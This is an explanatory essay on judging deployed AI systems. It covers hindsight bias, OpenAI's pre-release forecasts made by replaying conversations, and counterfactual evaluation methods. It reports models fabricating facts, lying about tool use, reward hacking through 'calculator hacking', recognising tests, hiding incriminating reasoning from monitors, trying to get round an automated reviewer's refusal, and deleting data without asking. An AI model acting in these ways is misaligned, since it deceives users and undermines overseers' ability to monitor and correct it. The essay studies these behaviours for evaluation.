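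The Nixon study is evidence that a team's memory of what it expected is unreliable. A dated document that records predictions, with probabilities and reasons, removes the need to rely on memory. OpenAI has frozen predictions like this before release. People may still judge a reasonable forecast harshly because it was wrong. Recording the reasons may help with that too, since Aiyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which outcome bias shrank when judges considered the decision-maker's intentions first.

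Reviewers who do not know the outcome cannot be biased by it, whereas Fischhoff's students who were told the outcome and tried to ignore it mostly failed. Woods and colleagues recommend a related method, in which "neutral observers" with similar expertise receive the information available at each point in the incident and say what they would have done. This is difficult after a famous failure. One option is to give engineers from another team files on both failed and uneventful releases, each ending on the day of the decision.

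Comparison cases are useful mainly for calculating rates. Without the 90 uneventful releases, nobody could have calculated the 9%. Comparison cases can also change the explanation of a failure. After an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, people in the industry pointed to earlier flights that had landed safely even though their crews had made similar "mode errors", acting as though the automation was in a different mode from the one it was in. Woods and colleagues see these flights as evidence of a weakness in the design rather than a simple mistake by one crew.

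**Reviews without blame.** The usual argument is that people who expect punishment will hide what they know. Fischhoff adds that punishing people for errors in a fallible system without improving the system is unfair and self-defeating. Woods and colleagues warn that blaming designers or managers instead of operators repeats the mistake, because an investigation that stops at "designer error" has not explained why the error happened. This remedy has the weakest evidence of the four. In *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, lists blame-free culture among the piecemeal efforts that have failed to produce widespread improvements in healthcare. But hospitals tried it alongside many other changes, so their results don't isolate its effect. Reviewers who avoid blame should still say when a decision was poor, or the company will repeat it.

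### Near misses and ordinary work

Outcome bias also affects which cases people choose to study. Aiyer and colleagues cite research on basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it. Similarly, a software team may skip the review when a release narrowly avoids disaster.

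A near miss is an event in which something went wrong but chance or a late correction prevented harm. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, and reviewers can learn from them before anyone gets hurt, but they may disagree about what a near miss shows. If a customer notices that a phone company's assistant has misstated how much they owe, one reviewer may conclude that the safeguards worked and another that the company was lucky. To settle the question, the company has to find out how often customers fail to notice such errors.

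The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel recommends studying ordinary success. He calls the older approach Safety-I, in which safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, and his alternative Safety-II, in which it means that as many things as possible go right. He argues that successes and failures happen in basically the same way, so investigators need to understand how work usually succeeds before they can explain a failure. Suppose call-centre staff skip an AI assistant's checklist when a customer is upset. A review of one disastrous call would probably recommend enforcing the checklist, but a review of ordinary calls might find that staff skip it 50 times a day and solve those customers' problems sooner.

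Leveson objects that Safety-I describes an approach no industry has mainly relied on. Hospitals, for instance, do not wait for an outbreak before starting infection control. She also finds "going right" too vague to be useful, because a chemical plant can meet its production quota more often while releasing more toxic waste. Her most important objection for retrospective analysis is that success breeds overconfidence. A long run without accidents lowers people's estimate of the risk without lowering the risk, and it is evidence only about the conditions the system has already met.

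She recommends that reviewers study hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm, such as a patient receiving the wrong medication. Some patients given the wrong drug will be unharmed, but reviewers who looked only at those cases would not learn why the hospital keeps making the error.

*Safe by design?* (2020), a Surfing Complexity blog post written during a workshop where Leveson spoke, contrasts her view with that of resilience engineering, the school to which Safety-II belongs. Leveson thinks that if safety depends on people adapting, the designers have not done their job. Resilience engineers reply that this dependence is inevitable in complex systems. Adaptations usually make a system safer, but investigators often notice them only when they contribute to an incident.

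Leveson is right that uneventful use is weak evidence of safety. A million conversations about opening hours do not show how an assistant handles disputed debts. But her own method also requires studying cases that ended well, because giving someone the wrong drug is a hazard even when it does no harm. The resilience engineers' point about adaptation applies most strongly after release, when users are already compensating for faults the designers have not found. The most informative successes are therefore those in which a hazard was present and no harm followed.

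### When a success counts in the design's favour

Before crediting a design with a success, reviewers must show that the difficult situation arose, that the design handled it, and that neither luck nor a user's correction explains the result.

Suppose the phone company's assistant should ask which account a customer means when she has more than one. Reviewers read 10,000 conversations, and all of them end with the correct balance. Only 40 of the customers had two accounts, so the other 9,960 conversations are no evidence about this feature. The assistant asked in 30 of the 40 conversations and guessed in the other ten. Five guesses were wrong, but those customers noticed the mistake and corrected it. The feature therefore worked in 75% of the relevant cases, though judged by outcomes alone, it would appear to have worked in all of them. The five wrong guesses are near misses, and the assistant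 needs the same fix for the five that were right by luck.

Luck is harder to rule out when each case provides less evidence. If a situation leads to harm only one time in ten without a safeguard, then a safeguard that does nothing will still see five harmless outcomes in a row 59% of the time (0.9^5). It takes 29 such situations before the chance of a completely harmless run falls below 5%, so a team that praises the safeguard after five good results has very little evidence that it works.

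Users' corrections can also hide a system's faults from its designers. Woods and colleagues describe a flight in 1991 on which a serious fire broke out around a wing. The cockpit displays produced 54 warning messages, many of them contradictory, but none indicated a fire. The crew suspected an engine that was working normally and learned of the fire from air traffic control only after landing. Everyone got out safely. The plane happened to be carrying four pilots instead of the usual two, and they worked through more than 20 emergency checklists on the way down. Reviewers who judged the flight by its outcome alone could have counted it as a success for the warning system.

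## How well do forecasts made before release match what happens after it?

Predictions written down before a release guard against hindsight bias, and outsiders can later score them against the results. OpenAI published a method for making them, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had newer models answer messages from old ChatGPT conversations, counted the bad replies, and compared the counts with what happened in real use.

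### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model. They cut each one off after a message from the user and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply. The earlier part of the conversation, including the old model's replies, stays as it was.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
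4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and write instructions by which a grader, itself a model, recognises each one. They record how often each kind occurs, then freeze both the instructions and the forecasts.
5. After the release, the same grader labels replies that the new model gave to real users.

The share of bad replies is the predicted rate in step 4 and the realised rate in step 5. Suppose the phone company replays 200,000 old conversations with a new version of its assistant, and the grader finds 30 replies that misstate a debt. The predicted rate is 15 per 100,000. If the grader finds 45 in a sample of the same size after release, the realised rate is 22.5 per 100,000. The multiplicative error is the larger rate divided by the smaller, or 1.5, so forecasts that are too high or too low by the same factor have the same error. Because the ratio is undefined when a count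 is zero, Williams and colleagues add half a case to every count and one reply to every total.

Using one grader for both samples makes the comparison fair but also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half the misstated debts, both rates will be half their true values, and the error will still be 1.5.

### Which forecasts were blind

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The models were the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. Each forecast needs conversations from an earlier model, so only the last three launches could be scored. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine covered misaligned behaviour, such as inventing search results, and signs that the model treated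 the conversation as a test.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, made when the outcomes already existed. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which were blind to the measured outcomes but came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release the model. By 20 April, OpenAI had been serving the model for six weeks and may have learned about its behavior in other ways.

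Williams and colleagues say the March registration came before the release, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March. The discrepancy matters little because the conversations used for scoring began on 12 March.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its figures. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and a programming error had made one of the rival methods perform worse. Both mistakes made the simulation look better than it should have. The paper gives the results before and after the corrections.

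### Up or down?

The simplest use of a forecast is to learn whether a fault will become more or less common. OpenAI already had a set of "Challenging Prompts" for this, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. If a new model fails on more of these prompts than its predecessor did, the natural prediction is that failures in real use will rise.

Simulation and Challenging Prompts both cover nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 cases over three launches. The actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

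That gap comes from only five cases, three of which concern extremism. No model had failed any of the Challenging Prompts on extremism, so they gave no basis for predicting a rise or a fall, and the researchers scored this as wrong. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Finding no failures is a real weakness in a test, but harder prompts might fix this. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

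Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, so most of the evidence on direction is retrospective. Simulation got the direction right in all four, and Challenging Prompts did in two. A forum summary, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, incorrectly attributes the 12 out of 13 result to the GPT-5.4 study.

### Why the old rate was hard to beat

Predicting the rate itself is harder. Over 60 combinations of category and launch, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5.

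These figures are less impressive than they seem. Realised rates in GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, and with a spread that wide, almost any sensible guess will correlate well with the outcomes. For example, guessing that every rate will stay where it was with GPT-5.2 gives a correlation of 0.87, calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.88 for the simulation. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

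Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this naive forecast, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). Their test takes the difference between the two methods in each of the 20 categories and reverses the signs in every possible combination, more than a million in all. In about 66% of the combinations, simulation did at least as well relative to the naive forecast as it did in the real data.

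The researchers' explanation is that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories. Where little changes, the old rate is a nearly correct forecast, and any constant bias in the simulation makes it less accurate than the old rate. Simulation was closer in three of the nine categories that changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and in eight of the 11 that changed more. However, the comparison in those 11 categories favours simulation by construction, because the old rate must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

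The scoring rule also matters. It measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were true. For rare behaviours, the penalty compared with a perfect forecast is approximately

r × (x − 1 − ln x),

where r is the realised rate and x is the forecast divided by r. A forecast of half the true rate costs 0.19r. That is about 62 points for a fault with a rate of 322 per 100,000, but only one point for a fault with a rate of 5. Common faults therefore dominate the total. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

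| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Closer guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Old rate |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Old rate |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Old rate |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |

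Across all 20 categories, simulation scored about 65 points worse than the old rate. It did 100 points worse on fabricated facts and 57 worse on calculator hacking, but its excellent forecast for lying about tools was 97 points better. Without fabricated facts, simulation would have scored better overall. Because the result depends so heavily on three categories, the test is weak evidence either way. It does not show that the two methods are equally good, and the old rate can never predict an increase.

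Simulation came closer to the rates observed after release than rates derived from Challenging Prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the Challenging Prompts rates came from lines fitted to only three earlier models, and the researchers corrected the fit after seeing the outcomes. They say this result should not count as confirmation.

### The worst miss

The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its designers wanted.

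The rate with GPT-5.2 was 11.0 per 100,000 replies. Simulation predicted that it would fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. In a service that sends a million replies a day, that is 352 cases daily instead of the predicted 17. Predicting a fall made the error worse, because a manager might have concluded that the problem was almost solved and moved engineers to other work.

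Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that replay can discover new faults. The researchers found it when they audited a simulated launch of GPT-5.1, and it is the only significant new misalignment in ChatGPT that they know of from these launches. OpenAI writes at one point that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", but the audit took place after release, and the paper says only that the method would have surfaced it. The researchers already knew about the habit, and it was fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would catch a rarer, unknown fault.

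Before GPT-5.4 was released, researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT replies. Their audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour at exactly that rate would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size. The conclusion assumes that the audit would detect anything that appears at least ten times, which the researchers did not test with unfamiliar faults.

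### Changed conversations or an unrealistic test

A forecast can fail because users brought different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. They then had three rates for each behaviour:

- the forecast, from GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's conversations;
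- the same-model replay, from GPT-5.4 answering its own conversations again in the simulation;
- the realised rate, from GPT-5.4's original replies to users.

The forecast and the same-model replay use the same model in the same simulation, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. The same-model replay and the realised rate share a model and a mix of conversations, so any difference between them comes from the simulation or from chance.

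Suppose the three rates for the phone company's assistant are 10, 12 and 36 per 100,000. The change in conversations contributes a factor of 1.2 and the unrealistic simulation a factor of 3, so the forecast is off by a factor of 3.6. The two errors can also partly cancel. If the rates are 10, 20 and 12.5, the forecast is off by a factor of only 1.25, even though the change in conversations contributes a factor of 2 and the simulation a factor of 1.6 in the opposite direction. A single accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is realistic.

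In the GPT-5.4 study, the simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the simulation must have distorted that rate by a factor of at least eight.

The researchers suspect the main cause was software. They generated the replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, and have since changed this. Calculator hacking also requires a working browser, and a web search repeated months later may return different results. The paper does not establish which of these mattered most.

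OpenAI regards this as good news, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. That view is reasonable for successive models released a few months apart. Changes in conversations had a small effect in these results, but they may have a larger one for a model with a major new ability, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming otherwise.

After release, the rate of misbehaviour in a typical category varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. The GPT-5.4 outcomes cover two weeks in March, so the forecast errors might have been different in another fortnight. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, but they add that OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these periods, so users may not have caused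 all of the variation.

### Coding agents

An agent that edits files and sends network requests is much harder to replay, because the files have changed since the original conversation. Researchers also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it could do the damage they want to forecast.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second model imitate the tools. When the agent issues a command, this model writes the response a real system would probably have given. The researchers tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. If this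 judge could not tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it.

The researchers had refined the instructions for both the imitator and the judge over eight rounds. A later judge was harder to fool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulated version won 42% of the time when the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was both the agent and the judge.

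That test also produced a forecast that Sol would be more likely than its predecessor to take serious actions that users would object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI reports that it found increases of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company. However, some of the replayed tasks came from staff using an earlier version of Sol, so the forecast was not based only on the old model's traffic.

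### Models that recognise a test

Replay is also meant to deal with models that behave differently when they know they are being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from real use or a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment. They also looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

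| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% in alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

By these measures, simulated conversations resemble real ones far more than ordinary tests do. The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests were often homework or people trying out the model. A reply under the forum summary adds that the model tends to mention tests when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which also happens in real use.

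The comparison leaves out the Challenging Prompts, which also come from real conversations. OpenAI says many of its traditional tests do not have this problem because they use such conversations. The table is therefore evidence for using real conversations in general, not specifically for sampling them at random.

Results for a later model are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which a mixture of models had done. Monitors raised 34 serious flags against Astra and 73 against Sol. Among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

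That check removes only the cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The monitors judge misalignment by reading this reasoning, so some of the drop in flags could come from Astra revealing less rather than behaving better. But Astra also did better on tests of what models do. In one, it never tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer, while Sol did so in 5% of runs. The improvement is probably real, but the number of flags does not reliably measure its size.

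### A version for outsiders

Only a developer has recent private conversations to replay. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. The researchers had recent models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misalignment with those in OpenAI's private data.

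Predictions for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were wrong by roughly a factor of three on average. Using a slightly different set of categories, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Individual forecasts could be much worse. Across five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean an actual rate of anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

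An outsider may only want to know which of two models misbehaves less. Forecasts based on WildChat conversations identified that model correctly 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The conversations also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though people wrote them before this behavior existed.

WildChat did worst in six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that "raw" errors in these six were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. They also give an average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures must come from different calculations. Errors for the six were also significantly larger on a separate statistical measure. This is probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. About two thirds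 of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because the grader has to know what the model was unsure about to recognize that it was concealed.

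Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates its own high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of these 11 almost matched. But the researchers had no private data from the other companies to check either ranking against. They acknowledge that both rankings may reflect how well the models handle ordinary requests. The judge was an OpenAI model, which could bias its judgements in favour of other OpenAI models.

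### What replay cannot show

Replay can only test a model on requests that people made to an older one. If the phone company's old assistant could not accept pictures, its records contain no photographed letters, and a replay could not predict failures on them, however large it was. OpenAI's study had a similar gap because it excluded conversations with file attachments. It also excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, other companies' programs, Codex and everyone who had refused to let OpenAI use their data to improve models. People may choose Temporary Chats or refuse permission because their questions are sensitive, so the rates in those conversations could be quite different.

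Users also adapt to a model. Someone who finds that a new version gives better medical answers may start asking it about more serious symptoms. Replay keeps the user's messages fixed and generates only one reply, so it cannot show what the user would ask next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That result may hold for most categories but not for harms that build up over weeks. The study forecast a rate of 10.6 per 100,000 for replies that encourage emotional dependence, and the actual rate was 32.1, though the paper does not say whether generating only one reply caused the gap.

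Replay might have caught the flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update. It would at least have shown how the new version answered real requests for personal advice, which OpenAI's prepared questions did not. But someone would still have had to define sycophancy as a category or notice it in an audit, and then give that result more weight than the favourable user ratings.

Forecasts miss very rare harms because the sample is too small. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Researchers could replay more of the risky conversations and weight the results afterwards, but they would still miss a danger created by a new ability if no old conversation touches on it. For such harms, OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and other targeted tests.

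### Forecasts without a scorecard

The forum summary argues that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". OpenAI has since published several forecasts but has had trouble scoring them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) predicted that about 0.056% of the model's replies would break the harassment policy before any filters outside the model acted. The card called the method experimental and said some estimates had significant biases.

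By July the company had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those predictions with what had happened. In the GPT-5.6 card, it promised to make such comparisons a priority. OpenAI also predicted there that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies by Sol (0.0086%) would contain harassment, 85% below the figure in the earlier card. Almost all of that difference must come from the changed measurement, because OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it ran both models through the new simulation.

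Running the old and new models through the same simulation improves on the earlier method. If the simulation halves the rate of a fault for both models, the ratio between them will still be right, but this works only if the distortion affects both equally. OpenAI also tested the new simulation by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, and the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. The simulation of Sol contained no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because the previous forecast for that fault was 21 times too low.

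The safety and alignment chapters of the September GPT-6 Astra card contain new simulated rates but do not compare the GPT-5.6 forecasts with outcomes. Other laboratories do not appear to publish such forecasts alongside the rates observed after release. The GPT-5.4 study therefore remains the main public test of the method, and it covers one company, one launch with blind forecasts and two weeks of use.

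A developer can improve its simulation and still check old forecasts by running both the old and new graders on the new model's conversations. Some forecasts still can't be scored. If a replay predicts a sharp rise in some fault and the developer retrains the model in response, nobody will observe how often the fault would have occurred in the version the forecast described.

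## How can a review tell whether the system made the difference?

A developer who retrains a model because of a worrying forecast never sees how the original version would have behaved in use. Similarly, no record of use shows what would have happened without the system. If 81% of the customers who ask the phone company's assistant a question get a correct answer, the logs don't show what share of everyone who asked would have found the answer on their bill or through the old helpline. The assistant made almost no difference if that share is 79%, but a large one if it is 40%.

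The counterfactual is what would have happened without the system, or if the system had acted differently. Nobody can record it, because a customer, for example, either used an AI assistant on a given occasion or did not. A reviewer has to estimate it from other cases, and the estimate is less reliable the more those cases differ from the ones under review.

### Outcomes that only some cases have

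As a student, the Google DeepMind researcher Alexander D'Amour advised a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether an algorithm would choose borrowers better than its loan officers did. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) explains why the company could answer only half the question from its records. It could look up whether people the officers approved but the algorithm would have refused had defaulted, but it had no repayment data on people the officers refused but the algorithm would have approved, because they never received loans.

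*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. Its main example is bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether the defendant returns for trial.

In an invented case, loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of those default, a rate of 10%. The algorithm would have approved 500 of those 600, of whom 30 defaulted, plus 100 applicants whom the officers refused. Its default rate could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the 100 would have defaulted, to almost 22%, if all of them would have. Leaving out the 100 gives a rate of 6%, which looks like a clear improvement on the officers' 10%. The officers may have refused those 100 for a reason that no form recorded, such as an evasive answer in an interview. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that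 ignoring such unrecorded causes produces misleading evaluations, and lists the same problem in medical diagnosis, hiring and tax audits.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose loan applicants are assigned to officers more or less at random, and a lenient officer approves 90 out of 100 while a strict one approves 70. A reviewer takes the lenient officer's 90 and lets the algorithm drop the 20 it rates as riskiest. The reviewer knows how the remaining 70 loans turned out, so there is no need to guess what would have happened with refused ones. If four of those 70 borrowers defaulted, compared with seven of the strict officer's 70, the algorithm chose better at the same approval rate. However, the method cannot test an algorithm that would approve more people than the most lenient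 officer does.

An experiment can settle more. D'Amour describes recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that randomizes whether a human gets the algorithm's advice, while the human still makes every decision. For example, 1,000 applicants might go to officers who get the advice and another 1,000 to officers who don't.

| | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
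| With advice | 560 | 40 | 400 |
| Without advice | 540 | 60 | 400 |

Because applicants were split into the two groups at random, each group contains about the same number of people who would default if they got a loan, although nobody knows that number. Officers with advice approved 20 fewer of them, so they must have refused 20 more. By the same reasoning, they refused 20 fewer people who would have repaid. The company can therefore measure how much the advice improved the officers' decisions without knowing whether any refused applicant would have repaid. It still can't calculate exactly how well the algorithm would do by itself, though D'Amour explains that combining both groups narrows the range of possible answers.

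### Predictions that change what they predict

Even complete outcome data can mislead when the system helped cause the outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant more interest because its model predicts a high risk of default. The higher payments then make default more likely.

Some invented numbers show how this can escape notice. Suppose borrowers default 8% of the time at the bank's basic interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk leads to enough extra interest to raise the real risk by 0.2 points:

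1. The model predicts 8%. The extra interest pushes the default rate to 9.6%.
2. Engineers see more defaults than the model predicted, conclude that borrowers have changed, and retrain it on the new data. It now predicts 9.6%, and the rate rises to 9.92%.
3. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 10%.

Monitoring would now show that the average prediction is perfectly accurate, although the model's own effect on interest rates causes a fifth of the defaults. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at such a point "performatively stable". They prove that repeated retraining leads there if outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model and some technical conditions hold. Until then, the problem looks like distribution shift, and engineers who treat it that way will keep retraining without asking what caused the shift.

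A prediction can also prevent what it predicts. If a traffic app forecasts a jam and drivers avoid the road, no jam forms and the forecast appears wrong. An app retrained on that day's data would forecast a clear road, drivers would return, and the jam would appear. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example in which retraining switches back and forth like this forever. Similarly, when hospital staff treat patients flagged by a sepsis alert, successful treatment can make a correct alert look false.

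Accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a system helped anyone. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however strongly the predictions influence the outcome, but that such predictions are often undesirable. To learn whether the bank's model does good or harm, a reviewer would have to compare the bank's borrowers with similar people whose interest rate did not depend on the prediction.

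### Estimating what another policy would have done

Reviewers can recover some of the missing comparison if the system makes part of its choices at random and logs the probability, or "propensity", of each action it takes. They can then use inverse propensity weighting to estimate how well a policy would perform without putting it into operation. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (Narita, 2018) traces this technique to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

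The phone company wants to know what would happen if every case went to a human. The assistant now passes 80% of complex cases and 10% of simple ones to staff, choosing at random within each kind. Staff resolve some of the cases they receive.

| | All cases | Chance of going to a human | Went to a human | Resolved there | Resolved ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 200 | 0.8 | 160 | 96 | 120 |
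| Simple | 800 | 0.1 | 80 | 76 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 240 | 172 | 880 |

The raw success rate is 172 out of 240, or about 72%. It is too low as an estimate for all cases, because two thirds of the cases that reached staff were complex, compared with one fifth of all cases. The weighted estimate corrects this by dividing each result by the probability of the action, then averaging over all cases, including those that never went to a human:

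(96/0.8 + 76/0.1) / 1,000 = 0.88, or 88%.

A simple case had a one in ten chance of reaching a human, so each one that did represents ten simple cases. Each complex case that reached a human represents only 1.25 complex cases.

A reviewer can use the same log to estimate how the assistant would do if it kept every case. Suppose it resolved 12 of the 40 complex cases and 648 of the 720 simple cases that it kept. The probability of keeping a case was 0.2 for complex cases and 0.9 for simple ones, so the weighted estimate of its success rate is (12/0.2 + 648/0.9) / 1,000, or 78%. Staff did better on both kinds of case, resolving 60% of complex cases against the assistant's 30%, and 95% of simple cases against its 90%. Their raw success rate was still lower, at 72% against 87%, because they got most of the complex cases, so a manager comparing raw rates might wrongly conclude that the assistant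 outperforms them.

The company currently resolves 832 of every 1,000 cases. Sending every case to humans would raise this to about 880, but would also give the staff more than four times as many cases. The estimate assumes they would work just as well under that load. If customers had to wait 40 minutes and hung up, the company would resolve fewer than 880.

### Three conditions for weighting

**The log must contain the probability of each action.** *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) describes systems that store this probability along with the action. Reviewers can sometimes estimate a missing probability from how often the system took an action in similar cases, but the estimate depends on a record of everything that influenced the choice, so it is easier to store one extra number per decision.

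**Every action under study must have had some chance of being chosen in each type of case.** Suppose the log also contains 250 password resets, and the assistant always handles these itself. There are then no staff results to weight for resets. Staff might resolve none of them or all of them, so their success rate over all 1,250 cases could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Logging more resets would not narrow that range if the assistant handled all of those too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that standard corrections for biased samples often fail when decisions determine which outcomes are observed, even if the records contain all the relevant information. It suggests filling gaps with expert judgement where experts consistently agree, which helps only if the experts are right.

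*Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) notes that developers can meet this condition by giving every action a small minimum probability when they deploy a system. Sending one password reset in 50 to a human does little harm, but releasing one dangerous defendant in 50 to improve the statistics would be indefensible, so courts have to rely on existing differences between judges.

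**No unrecorded factor may influence both the action and the result.** Suppose staff take over simple conversations more often when customers sound angry, but the log shows only that they take over 10% of simple conversations overall. Half of the 800 customers with simple cases are angry. Staff take 60 of these and resolve 70% of their cases, and they take 20 calm customers and resolve 95% of theirs. They resolve 61 of the 80 cases, so the weighted estimate for simple cases is 76%. If staff had handled all 800, the figure would have been 82.5%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers when a judge sees information missing from the records. Its exact answers require that the recorded facts account for the selection and that every kind of case had some chance of being selected.

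Estimates can be unstable even when all three conditions hold. If the assistant had sent only 1% of simple cases to a human, staff would have received about eight, and each success would count as 100. One failure in place of a success would lower the overall estimate by ten percentage points. If staff happened to receive ten cases and resolved them all, the estimate would be (120 + 1,000)/1,000, or 112%, which is impossible.

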